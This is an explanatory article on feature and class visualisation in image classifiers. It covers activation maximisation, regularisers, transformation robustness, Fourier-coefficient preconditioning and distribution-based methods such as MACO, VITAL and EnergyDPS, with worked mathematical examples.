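# Class visualisation by optimisation and by distribution-based methods in neural network interpretability

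## What a class visualisation is

A class visualisation is a synthetic image meant to show what an image classifier responds to when it assigns a class. The classifier is a neural network that scores a picture against a fixed list of labels, often a thousand, such as "bell pepper" or "white shark". To visualise "bell pepper", a program typically starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels to raise the network's bell-pepper score. A person then looks at the resulting image and tries to infer what the network has learned. Feature visualisation is the broader term, which covers any part of a network, such as a class output, a single neuron or a whole channel. Researchers call the part they visualise the unit.

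People want such pictures because nobody wrote the rule that the classifier follows. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until most of the labels are correct, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading those weights.

### From pixels to a score

The network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning that each layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and the layer usually sets negative sums to zero. The results for one filter form a feature map, a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. A channel is one filter together with its map. The next layer applies its filters to these maps, so the patterns grow more complicated with depth,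 roughly from edges and colours to textures and parts of objects.

By the last convolutional layer the maps are small and there are a great many of them. *Wise-SrNet* (2021), a paper about what happens at this point, gives the example of 2,048 maps with 7 by 7 positions each. Most convolutional classifiers of recent years then apply global average pooling, an operation from *Network In Network* (2013): they average each map over its 49 positions. One number per channel survives, and the information about where in the image the pattern lay does not. Write $F_k$ for the average of channel $k$. The score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of these averages (usually with a constant added):

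$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Training sets the weight $w_k^c$, which fixes how much channel $k$ counts for or against class $c$. The score $S_c$ is the logit of the class, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding five to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. A class can therefore gain probability without any rise in its own logit if the logits of the other classes fall.

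Every operation between the pixels and the probabilities is a multiplication, an addition or some simple function, so calculus can give its slope. (Setting negative sums to zero puts a kink in the function, but this causes little trouble in practice.) The chain rule multiplies the slopes along the path to give how much an output would change if any earlier number changed slightly. Training uses this to calculate how the error depends on each weight, but the same method works for the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) hold the weights at their trained values and change the image instead. One backward pass through the network then gives the input gradient, $\partial S_c / \partial x$, which has an entry for every colour value of every pixel, or 150,528 entries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each entry gives how steeply the score would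 rise or fall if that colour value increased slightly.

### "Where" and "what"

Simonyan and colleagues used the input gradient in two ways. They made a saliency map by computing the gradient once on a real photograph, for the class the network ranked highest, and displaying its size at each pixel. The map shows which pixels of the photograph the score is most sensitive to. They also made class visualisations, which are not based on any photograph, by starting from a blank image and repeatedly changing it in the direction that raised the class score, with a penalty on extreme pixel values.

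The saliency map is a form of attribution, the family of methods that assign responsibility for a network's output to the parts of a given input. Another is the class activation map, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) derives from the weighted sum above by leaving out the averaging. The resulting sum $\sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j)$, where $f_k(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, gives the evidence for the class at that position. The values at all positions form a coarse heat map that can be laid over the photograph.

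Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, describe attribution as showing "where" but not "what". Suppose a heat map for "white shark" highlights the area around the fin. The network may be responding to a triangular outline, to grey against blue, or to the texture of broken water, and the heat map would look the same in each case. A visualisation is meant to distinguish these cases by depicting the evidence itself, without relying on a photograph. The two kinds of method therefore complement each other. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applies both to MicrobiaNet, a network for counting bacterial colonies. It generates synthetic images from noise to see which patterns the filters respond to most strongly, and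 computes class activation maps on training images to see which regions determine the count.

"Where" can also mean where in the network something happens. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) contrasts visualisation with the search for circuits, the paths along which information travels inside a network. A circuit shows this kind of location, but it too leaves open which information is travelling.

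### Real photographs as the alternative

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These photographs are called dataset examples, and finding them requires no image synthesis. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, report that researchers commonly look at the top nine. The images are sure to be recognisable because they are photographs, and they contain no artefacts from an optimiser.

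They are also ambiguous. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) had already found it unclear how many examples to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each input is responsible for the activation. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on a picture of a bird on a branch. The unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. More photographs help only if the collection includes each without the other, and for more unusual combinations it may not.

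Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave this ambiguity as the main reason for optimising an image instead. They wrote that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." This is plausible because the search follows the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image. If the unit ignores branches, making a patch of the image more branch-like doesn't change its activation, so the gradient has no component in that direction and doesn't steer the search towards adding a branch. If a branch does appear, the network probably uses branches as evidence for birds.

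The argument has merit, but it does not make dataset examples obsolete. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that photographs show a range, from weak to strong activations and across different kinds of object, whereas optimisation generally gives one extreme case. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that people who had studied photographs correctly chose which of two new images would strongly activate a unit 92% of the time, against 82% for people who had studied synthetic images. Prediction is a somewhat different task from finding causes, since a branch is a good clue to a bird unit as long as birds keep sitting on branches. Still, anyone who prefers synthetic images needs to explain what they add.

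### The natural image distribution

Olah and colleagues found that unconstrained optimisation produces images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the network nevertheless responds strongly. Nearly every possible grid of pixel values looks like television static, and photographs make up only a minute fraction of the possibilities. The natural image distribution, usually written $p(x)$, is the probability distribution from which ordinary photographs can be thought of as drawn. It gives a street scene or a sleeping dog far more probability than static.

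Researchers work with datasets sampled from $p(x)$ and models that imitate it, because nobody can write down $p(x)$ itself. Any technique for keeping a visualisation recognisable assumes something about which images are likely. This assumption is called a prior, and it can be as simple as the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

The prior also risks adding features to the image that the network does not use. Olah and colleagues arrange the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to dataset examples, and warn that misleading correlations return as the images become more realistic. For example, birds often appear with branches in $p(x)$, so a method that pulls the image towards real photographs may add a branch whether or not the network responds to it. The severity of this problem depends on what the method takes from real images, which differs considerably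 between existing methods.

The least demanding option is to fix one simple statistic. Any image can be written as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and in photographs much of the strength is typically in the coarse ones. MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, gives every visualisation the average balance of wave strengths in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the search changes only how the waves line up. This adds very little information about what photographs contain, since a formless cloud can have the same balance as a shark. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to picture groups of neurons, overstates the effect by describing it as ensuring that the image remains within the natural image distribution, because an image with a natural balance of waves can still look unlike any photograph.

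Class visualisations draw much more on real photographs when the synthetic image has to resemble them in its hidden activations, the values in the layers between pixels and logits. In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues choose random photographs of a class as references, then adjust the synthetic image until the activations in each channel have a similar distribution to those of the photographs. The photographs act as a prior, but their properties can influence the result only if they change the network's activations. Such properties can include a background that the network registers but does not use for the class.

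One can also replace $p(x)$ with a model that generates images, and sample from it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with EnergyDPS, which uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into plausible images in many small steps. EnergyDPS samples from a tilted distribution, a reweighted version in which images that activate the unit more become more probable. This produces varied images instead of one optimum. However, the method relies on a second network, with its own biases, to represent what photographs look like. Zhou and colleagues concede that such a prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

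### The line of work, and a disputed label

Erhan and colleagues named activation maximisation in 2009, working with networks trained on handwritten digits and on natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. They also sampled images from a generative network while holding one of its units on. The samples tended to look like training examples, while the maximised images looked more like parts of them. The group thought the maximised images might show more accurately what a single unit does. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to the thousand classes of ImageNet. In 2017 Olah and colleagues made the images much clearer by optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels and by randomly shifting, scaling and rotating the image during optimisation. Their method worked poorly on newer, deeper networks, so Fel and colleagues developed MACO in 2023. In 2025 Görgün and colleagues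 objected that MACO's images were still full of repeated fragments and proposed VITAL. EnergyDPS followed in May 2026 and was tested on features inside the vision model DINOv3, not on the classes of a classifier.

The two most recent papers describe VITAL differently. Görgün and colleagues present it as a change of objective, aligning the image with the feature distributions of real data "instead of" maximising an activation. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless list it under activation maximisation, in the same row of their taxonomy as MACO and the 2017 method, reasoning that such methods search for a single image by regularised optimisation.

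VITAL's own description of its objective is the accurate one. VITAL minimises the mismatch with the reference images plus two mild penalties on the pixels, and this objective does not include the target's activation. That puts VITAL close to feature inversion, the reconstruction of an image from its activations, which *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) treats as a separate family from activation maximisation. Zhou and colleagues have a point about the form of the output, because VITAL takes gradient steps towards one image and does not sample from a distribution over many.

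"Distribution-based" is therefore best used broadly, for any method that shapes the visualisation with statistics of real images or a model of their distribution. The term then covers both VITAL and EnergyDPS. It also covers MACO, which is a form of activation maximisation as well, because MACO maximises an activation under a constraint measured from real photographs.

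## The score that activation maximisation raises

Activation maximisation turns a question about a network into a search for an image. Write $s(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives image $x$. The search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,s(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

The regulariser $R(x)$ is a penalty that is larger for images that look less natural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The original version by Erhan and colleagues had almost no regulariser, and many later papers differ from it mainly in their choice of $R$.

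No formula gives $x^*$ directly, so the program starts from random noise and climbs to a nearby peak in the score. The score has many peaks, and this one may not be the highest. A different start could lead to a very different image, though Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often produce similar images.

### One step of the search

Call the image after $t$ steps $x_t$. The next step has four parts:

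1. The program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly and at random. Call this transformation $\tau$.
2. It runs the network on the transformed image and reads off the score, $s(\tau(x_t))$.
3. A backward pass through the network and the transformation gives the input gradient, the slope of the score for every colour value of $x_t$.
4. The program moves every colour value a little in the direction that raises the score and lowers the penalty:

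$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[\,s(\tau(x_t)) - \lambda R(x_t)\,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The loop ends after a set number of steps or when the activation reaches a threshold. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 in *Feature Visualization*, with Adam, an update rule that adapts the step size for each variable. (Both searches adjust Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, but the loop is the same.)

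*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows three stages of a search for a "golf ball" feature. The image begins as noise, then circular shapes emerge, and finally the surface has the texture of golf balls.

### Choosing the score

The same loop works for any part of the network with a usable gradient. In the table, $f_k(i,j)$ is again the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$.

| Target | Score to maximise | What the image shows |
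|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $f_k(i,j)$ at one position | The pattern that a channel detects, at one place in the image |
| Channel | The mean of $f_k(i,j)$ over all positions | The same pattern wherever it fits, often across the whole image |
| Layer | The sum of $f_k(i,j)^2$ over all channels and positions | An exaggerated version of whatever the layer already detects |
| Class logit | $S_c$ | Evidence for the class |
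| Class probability | $P_c$ | Evidence for the class relative to all other classes |

DeepDream, the 2015 technique known for filling photographs with eyes and animal faces, uses the layer target. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel target. Zhu and Cangelosi extended the channel target to a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. They treated one entry of that list, taken across all the patches, as a channel. They also maximised class logits in three convolutional networks and the transformer. All four networks produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug", although the transformer's images were generally more diffuse.

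### Logits and probabilities

For a class visualisation, researchers usually maximise the logit. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and an image has logits of 2 for bell pepper, 2 for cucumber and 1 for lemon. Softmax gives bell pepper a probability of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^2 + e^1} = \frac{7.39}{17.50} = 0.42$$

Now change the image so that cucumber falls to −1 and lemon to −2, while bell pepper stays at 2:

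$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^{-1} + e^{-2}} = \frac{7.39}{7.89} = 0.94$$

The probability has more than doubled only because the picture has become less like a cucumber or a lemon, while the evidence for a pepper has not changed.

The softmax probability $P_c$ of a target class $c$ can be increased by raising the target's logit or by lowering the logits of other classes. It changes at the rate $P_c(1-P_c)$ with respect to the target's logit and at the rate $-P_cP_j$ with respect to the logit of another class $j$. The second rate sums to $-P_c(1-P_c)$ over all the other classes, so lowering each of their logits by one increases the probability as much as raising the target's logit by one. With a thousand classes, there are 999 other logits to lower, and an image that lowers them need not contain anything a person would associate with the target. Zhu and Cangelosi give this as their reason for using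 logits.

Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits, but they were less sure why. They suggested a rival explanation, that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. This is plausible. If the target starts with a probability of 0.001, the slope $P_c(1-P_c)$ is also about 0.001, so the search gets a very weak signal. A common remedy is to maximise the logarithm of the probability:

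$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_j e^{S_j}$$

The slope of the log-probability with respect to the target's logit is $1 - P_c$, which is close to 1 at the start. Olah and colleagues tried this kind of reformulation and found that it seemed no better than using raw probabilities. This counts somewhat against the rival explanation, since strengthening the signal did not help. But the evidence is weak, because the gradients of the probability and the log-probability point in the same direction and differ only in length, which Adam largely compensates for. The article also gives no measurements, and softmax could cause difficulties of some other kind.

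It can also be reasonable to maximise a class's probability. Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximising the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the animals look alike. A similar class can even end up with a higher activation than the target. The image then shows what hartebeests share with impalas, so the softmax output or its logarithm is better suited to studying how the network tells them apart. The logit is the more direct target for the broader question of what counts as evidence for a class.

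### High-frequency noise

Nguyen and colleagues show what an unconstrained search produces for the bell-pepper output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network labels the final image "bell pepper", but a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning colour values that change sharply from one pixel to the next.

A similar search can produce adversarial examples, which are images with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network mislabel them. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of noise, a slight change can be enough to make the network classify the image as an ostrich.

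Some arithmetic shows how changes this small can matter. Suppose each of the 150,528 colour values in an image has a slope of 0.001, and each moves by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the score. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, but the logit rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5$$

If the other logits stay fixed, this multiplies the odds of the class by about 4.5. Gradient ascent on pixels produces noise by default, because each pixel follows its own gradient. Drawing a pepper requires thousands of pixels to change in a coordinated way.

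Some developers train classifiers on adversarial examples until small perturbations no longer change the label. Activation maximisation produces less noise on these adversarially robust classifiers, as one would expect if the noise and the adversarial examples have a common cause.

The network's architecture also contributes. Many networks shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions, in which the filter skips positions as it moves. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3 of a row, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 under only one. The backward pass adds up a contribution from every position that covers a pixel, so every other pixel tends to receive a larger gradient. In two dimensions this makes a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small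 window, has a similar effect because it sends the whole gradient to one position and none to its neighbours.

Olah and colleagues considered these operations an important part of the explanation but said they did not fully understand the noise. A later result fits their account. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and got clear pictures from early layers even before adding their full set of regularisers. They attribute this to the small number of convolutional blocks on the path back to the input. However, early layers also detect simpler patterns, which may be easier to draw, so the cause remains uncertain.

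### Penalties and filters

A regulariser has to remove the noise and leave the pattern. No simple rule does this perfectly, partly because the network responds to the noise, which is therefore not just an error of the search. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier work in which networks used high-frequency information that people cannot recognise. Each remedy below removes some of what the network responds to in order to produce an image that people can read.

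**The L2 penalty** adds up the squares of all the colour values, usually measured from an average grey:

$$R(x) = \lVert x \rVert_2^2 = \sum_i x_i^2$$

The penalty keeps a few pixels from growing extreme, but it also weakens strong contrast and saturated colour, which may be what the unit detects. It does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling a photograph into static leaves the penalty unchanged. It therefore limits how strong the noise can be without favouring smooth images over noisy ones.

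**Total variation** does depend on arrangement, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For each colour channel, Flovik uses the form

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

The pixel rows 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 1 both have an L2 penalty of 3, but the first has a total variation of 5 and the second only 1. Adding a total variation penalty therefore favours the clean edge over the flicker. The edge still incurs some penalty, and fine texture such as fur or feathers incurs a large one because it consists of many small edges.

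**Blurring** works without an explicit penalty. At each step the program smooths the image with an operator $r$, such as a Gaussian blur, before adding the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \eta\,\nabla_x s(x_t)$$

A blur weakens fine waves much more than coarse ones. Suppose it halves a fine wave at every step, and the gradient then adds one unit back. The wave settles at a strength of 2, since half of 2 plus 1 is 2. If the blur removes only 1% of a coarse wave per step, the same gradient builds that wave up to a strength of 100. Fine detail can therefore remain only where the gradient keeps strongly reinforcing it. The blur weakens real edges as well as noise, since a sharp edge is partly made of fine waves.

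**Bilateral filtering** is a blur that tries to spare the edges. It replaces each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of its neighbours $q$, where the weight falls with both distance and difference in colour:

$$w(p,q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_d^2} - \frac{\lVert x_p-x_q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

The constants $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_c$ set how quickly the weight falls. Pixels on opposite sides of a strong edge differ in colour, so they hardly mix. But the filter still removes faint texture, and it can preserve noise with enough contrast as if it were an edge. Olah and colleagues describe the improvement over ordinary blurring as slight.

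The right amount of smoothing also depends on the kind of unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared ordinary channels with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in the same layer of Stable Diffusion. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active components, and each SAE feature is a direction in activation space that it finds. The channels benefited from mild total variation regularisation and from blurring the gradient. The SAE features were "hypersensitive to smoothing", and their final settings used neither. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose these settings by eye and tested at most 30 units of each kind, so the result is more a reason for caution when copying regularisers from one kind of unit to another than a general law.

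### Random transformations

Transformation robustness takes a different approach and adds no term to the objective. The random transformation in the first part of each step means that, over many steps, the search is really maximising an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\,[\,s(\tau(x))\,]$$

A pattern contributes to this average only if the unit still responds when the image moves slightly. A checkerboard that alternates every pixel, for example, might excite the network only when it lines up with the grid of a strided convolution. A one-pixel shift swaps the light and dark squares, and the gradient then points towards the opposite pattern, so the gradients roughly cancel over many random shifts. An eye 40 pixels wide is almost the same after a one-pixel shift, so its gradients add up.

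*Feature Visualization* uses mild transformations. At each step the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by at most 5% and rotates it by at most 5 degrees. It then shifts the image again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Olah and colleagues found even small transformations very effective, especially when combined with a general control on high frequencies.

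Random transformations remove whatever in the image depends on exact position, size or angle. If a unit responds to lines at precisely one angle, large rotations will blur that preference. Random cropping also favours an image that repeats the pattern in many places, since any crop will then contain it.

Transformations can even change which pattern appears. One SAE feature in the Stable Diffusion study initially produced a muddy, crowd-like texture. Stronger transformations produced a cable-like structure instead, which also appeared in the feature's dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the transformations helped the search escape a poor local maximum. The match with the dataset examples supports this explanation, but without them it would be hard to know which image better represented the feature.

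### Recent uses on concepts and SAE features

Researchers still use activation maximisation, often on units that someone first has to find inside the network. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied concept directions. To find the direction for "car", they collected a network's activations on images with and without cars and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets. The direction $v$ that separates them is supposed to represent the concept. They then searched for an image whose activations $f(x)$ point the same way:

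$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{f(x)\cdot v}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of $f(x)$ stops the search from raising the score just by making all the activations larger. Optimising this objective alone often produced high-frequency artefacts, so random rotation, scaling and cropping were added.

The synthetic images for "car" contained what looked like roads and vegetation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes without any examples of the target concept, using images that the first probe had wrongly accepted. Over 148 concepts, these probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for ordinary probes. A probe can evidently score well by detecting a car's surroundings, a problem that the synthetic images helped to expose. The synthetic images did not reveal that some probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues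 found this with heat maps on photographs.

Flovik visualised SAE features of a classifier with ten classes, using a more traditional set of regularisers. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the activation of feature $l$, the objective is

$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$$

with random shifts, scaling and rotation at every step. The golf-ball image described above came from this procedure. Separately, Flovik weakened the "church" feature's influence on the classifier's final weights, and accuracy on churches fell to nearly zero while the other classes changed little. This is good evidence that the classifier needs the feature, although it doesn't test whether a synthetic image depicts a feature correctly.

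The method can also require changing the network. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained a classifier on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons derived from Parkinson's patients and healthy people. They maximised the average activation of an SAE feature over the image. Their autoencoder switches each feature fully on or off, which leaves no slope to follow, so they used a smooth switch during the search. They applied an L2 penalty to the Fourier coefficients and an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values, to the pixels. The L1 penalty favours dark backgrounds, so it acts as a prior suited to their microscope images. They also used random shifts, rotations of up to 15 degrees and scaling of up to 10%.

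The images resembled structures such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus, and Park and colleagues took this as support for their interpretation of the features. But they also ran each search with 48 combinations of four strengths of high-frequency suppression, four sizes of shift and three random starts to control how coarse or fine the images looked, so the coarseness of any one image depends partly on the settings chosen.

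In the Stable Diffusion study, the starting image mattered even more. Every search that began from random noise produced only noise, for both channels and SAE features. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore started from an image that the model had generated while they artificially strengthened the target feature. For one feature, the search clearly did more than add contrast to the starting image, which is a risk of starting this way. The strengthened images had no consistent diagonal structure, but the optimised ones showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, a diagonal composition shared by the feature's dataset examples. The strongest optimised image activated the feature at 10.6, while its maximum in normal operation was between 3 and 4.

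## Optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels

Optimising pixels directly tends to fill the image with noise. Filters and penalties remove noise, but they also remove some of what the network responds to. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* kept the same score but optimised the Fourier coefficients of the waves that make up the image.

### An image as a sum of waves

One can write any image as a sum of waves, each with its own direction and spacing. For one colour of an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the value at position $(p,q)$ is

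$$x(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{WH}} \sum_{u,v} X(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i (up/W + vq/H)}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ count how many cycles the wave completes across and down the image. The Fourier coefficient $X(u,v)$ is a complex number $a + ib$. Its magnitude, $r = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, gives the strength of the wave. Its phase, the angle $\varphi$ in $X = re^{i\varphi}$, gives the position of the light and dark bands, and adding half a turn to the phase swaps them. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts pixels to coefficients, and its inverse $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts them back, both without loss.

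Fel and colleagues write the 2017 method as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The search changes $z$ but keeps the weights $w$ fixed. Each wave has its own weight, and $\odot$ multiplies each entry of $z$ by the matching weight, so the wave's coefficient in the image is $X = wz$. Coarse waves get large weights and fine waves get small ones. Lucent, a software library that draws on the code behind the 2017 article, sets "decay power" to 1 by default, which corresponds to $w = 1/f$ for a wave of frequency $f$. Photographs follow roughly the same rule. On average, a wave with 32 cycles across the picture has about 1/32 the magnitude of a wave with one cycle.

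### Why the coefficients are uncorrelated

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so changing one pixel alone is unnatural. A good set of coordinates would let the search change each coordinate separately without breaking the correlations between pixels. Fourier coefficients come close to this if the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them.

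A ring of four pixels is enough to see why. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.8 with each of its two neighbours and a covariance of 0.7 with the pixel opposite. Consider two waves, a flat one and one that alternates at every pixel:

$$A = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4), \qquad B = \tfrac12(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4)$$

Every pixel has the same total covariance with the whole ring, $1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 3.3$. The covariance of $A$ and $B$ adds this total twice and subtracts it twice, so the two waves are uncorrelated even though every pair of pixels is strongly correlated. The variance of $A$ is 3.3, much larger than that of $B$, which is $1 - 0.8 + 0.7 - 0.8 = 0.1$.

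The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let $c(d)$ be the covariance of two pixels that are $d$ steps apart in a row of $N$ pixels. The covariance of the coefficients at frequencies $k$ and $l$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_k \overline{X_l}] = \frac1N \sum_d c(d)\, e^{-2\pi i k d/N} \sum_m e^{-2\pi i (k-l)m/N}$$

The last sum runs once over all positions $m$. If $k$ and $l$ differ, its terms are spread evenly around a circle and add up to zero. If they are equal, the sum is $N$, which leaves the variance of the wave. Whitening divides each coefficient by the square root of its variance, so that every wave has the same energy. The scale $w = 1/f$ is a simple approximation to the one that whitening requires.

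This assumption is only roughly true of photographs. The proof treats the left and right edges of the image as if they were joined, and skies are more common at the top of a picture than at the bottom. The article also slightly overstates the result by calling the coefficients independent, because they are only uncorrelated. A sharp edge appears where many waves have their crests in the same place, so their phases depend on one another. Rescaling each wave separately cannot capture this kind of structure, which includes most of what makes a shark recognisable.

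### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform deals with correlations between positions, but the red, green and blue values at a single position are also correlated, since a brighter spot usually has more of all three. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training images and removed it with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the colour covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as $LL^\top$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. The search adjusts colour coordinates $u$, and the program computes the ordinary colours as $Lu$.

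Take just red and green, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. The factor is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

A gradient step in $u$ changes the real colours by $LL^\top g = \Sigma g$ times the step size, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to red and green. If brightening both colours would raise the score, with $g = (1, 1)$, both rise by 1.9 times the step size. If more red and less green would raise it, with $g = (1, -1)$, red rises and green falls by only 0.1 times the step size. The search therefore changes brightness 19 times as fast as the contrast between red and green. Garish colours can still develop, but they take longer.

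The released code differs slightly from this description. In a forum thread, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset* (Chebykin and others, 2020), the questioner noticed that the colour matrix in Lucid, the software that accompanied the article, is not triangular and so cannot be a Cholesky factor. Its name suggests a square root computed by another decomposition, and when he multiplied it by itself, he got the colour covariance he had measured, up to a constant. The difference would not matter with plain gradient ascent, because any matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$ moves the colours by the same $\Sigma g$. It matters a little with Adam, whose path depends on the choice of coordinates.

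### The same peaks by a different path

Changing coordinates in this way is called preconditioning. Write the whole change as $x = Tz$, where $T$ scales the waves, applies the inverse transform and mixes the colours. As a function of $z$, the score is $s(Tz)$, and its gradient is $T^\top \nabla_x s$. Because $T$ is invertible, this is zero exactly where $\nabla_x s$ is zero. Each peak in the old coordinates is therefore a peak in the new ones, at the same height and with the same image. Only the steps change. Plain gradient ascent on $z$ moves the image by

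$$\Delta x = \eta\, T T^\top \nabla_x s$$

where ascent on pixels would move it by $\eta \nabla_x s$. Without the weights, the Fourier transform would just rotate the coordinates, $TT^\top$ would be the identity, and plain gradient ascent would follow the same path as before. The improvement for plain ascent comes from the weights and the colour matrix.

Suppose $w = 1/f$ and the score has the same slope $g$ with respect to the image's coefficients at frequencies 1 and 32. The slope with respect to $z$ is $wg$, so gradient ascent moves $z$ by $\eta w g$. The program then multiplies that movement by $w$ again, so the coefficient in the image changes by $\eta w^2 g$, which is 1,024 times as large at frequency 1 as at frequency 32. Adam divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradients. If the slope is steady, this cancels $g$ and the first $w$, so $z$ moves by about $\eta$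 whatever the slope. The coefficient in the image then changes by about $\eta w$, which is 32 times as large at frequency 1 as at frequency 32.

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 32 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 1 | 1/32 | 32 |
| Change in the image, plain gradient ascent | $\eta g$ | $\eta g / 1{,}024$ | 1,024 |
| Change in the image, Adam | about $\eta$ | about $\eta / 32$ | about 32 |

This can determine which peak the search reaches. Suppose two peaks lie near the starting image, one reached by strengthening the coarse wave and the other by strengthening the fine one. The slope is 1 towards the coarse peak and 3 towards the fine peak. Plain ascent on pixels moves three times as far towards the fine peak as towards the coarse one. With the weights, ascent moves 1 unit towards the coarse peak for every 3/1,024 units towards the fine one, or about 341 times as far towards the coarse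 peak. Both peaks still exist, but many more starting points now lead to the coarse one.

Preconditioning also differs from blurring the image at every step. *Feature Visualization* points out that such a blur is equivalent to a frequency-dependent penalty on each wave, so it changes the objective and moves its maxima. Blurring the gradient, however, is a form of preconditioning. If the blur halves a high-frequency wave in the gradient, that wave grows half as fast in the image, but the blur doesn't shrink what has already accumulated, so the wave can eventually reach any strength.

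### The 2017 recipe

The full method is as follows. The details of the starting values and colour range come from Lucent, and the rest comes from the 2017 article.

1. The program fills $z$ with small random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. It multiplies $z$ by $w$, applies the inverse Fourier transform and mixes the colours with the colour matrix. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then squeezes every colour value into the range from 0 to 1.
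3. It pads the image to avoid artefacts at the edges and applies the small random shifts, scaling and rotation described earlier.
4. It runs the network, works back to the gradient for $z$ and lets Adam update $z$ with a learning rate of 0.05.
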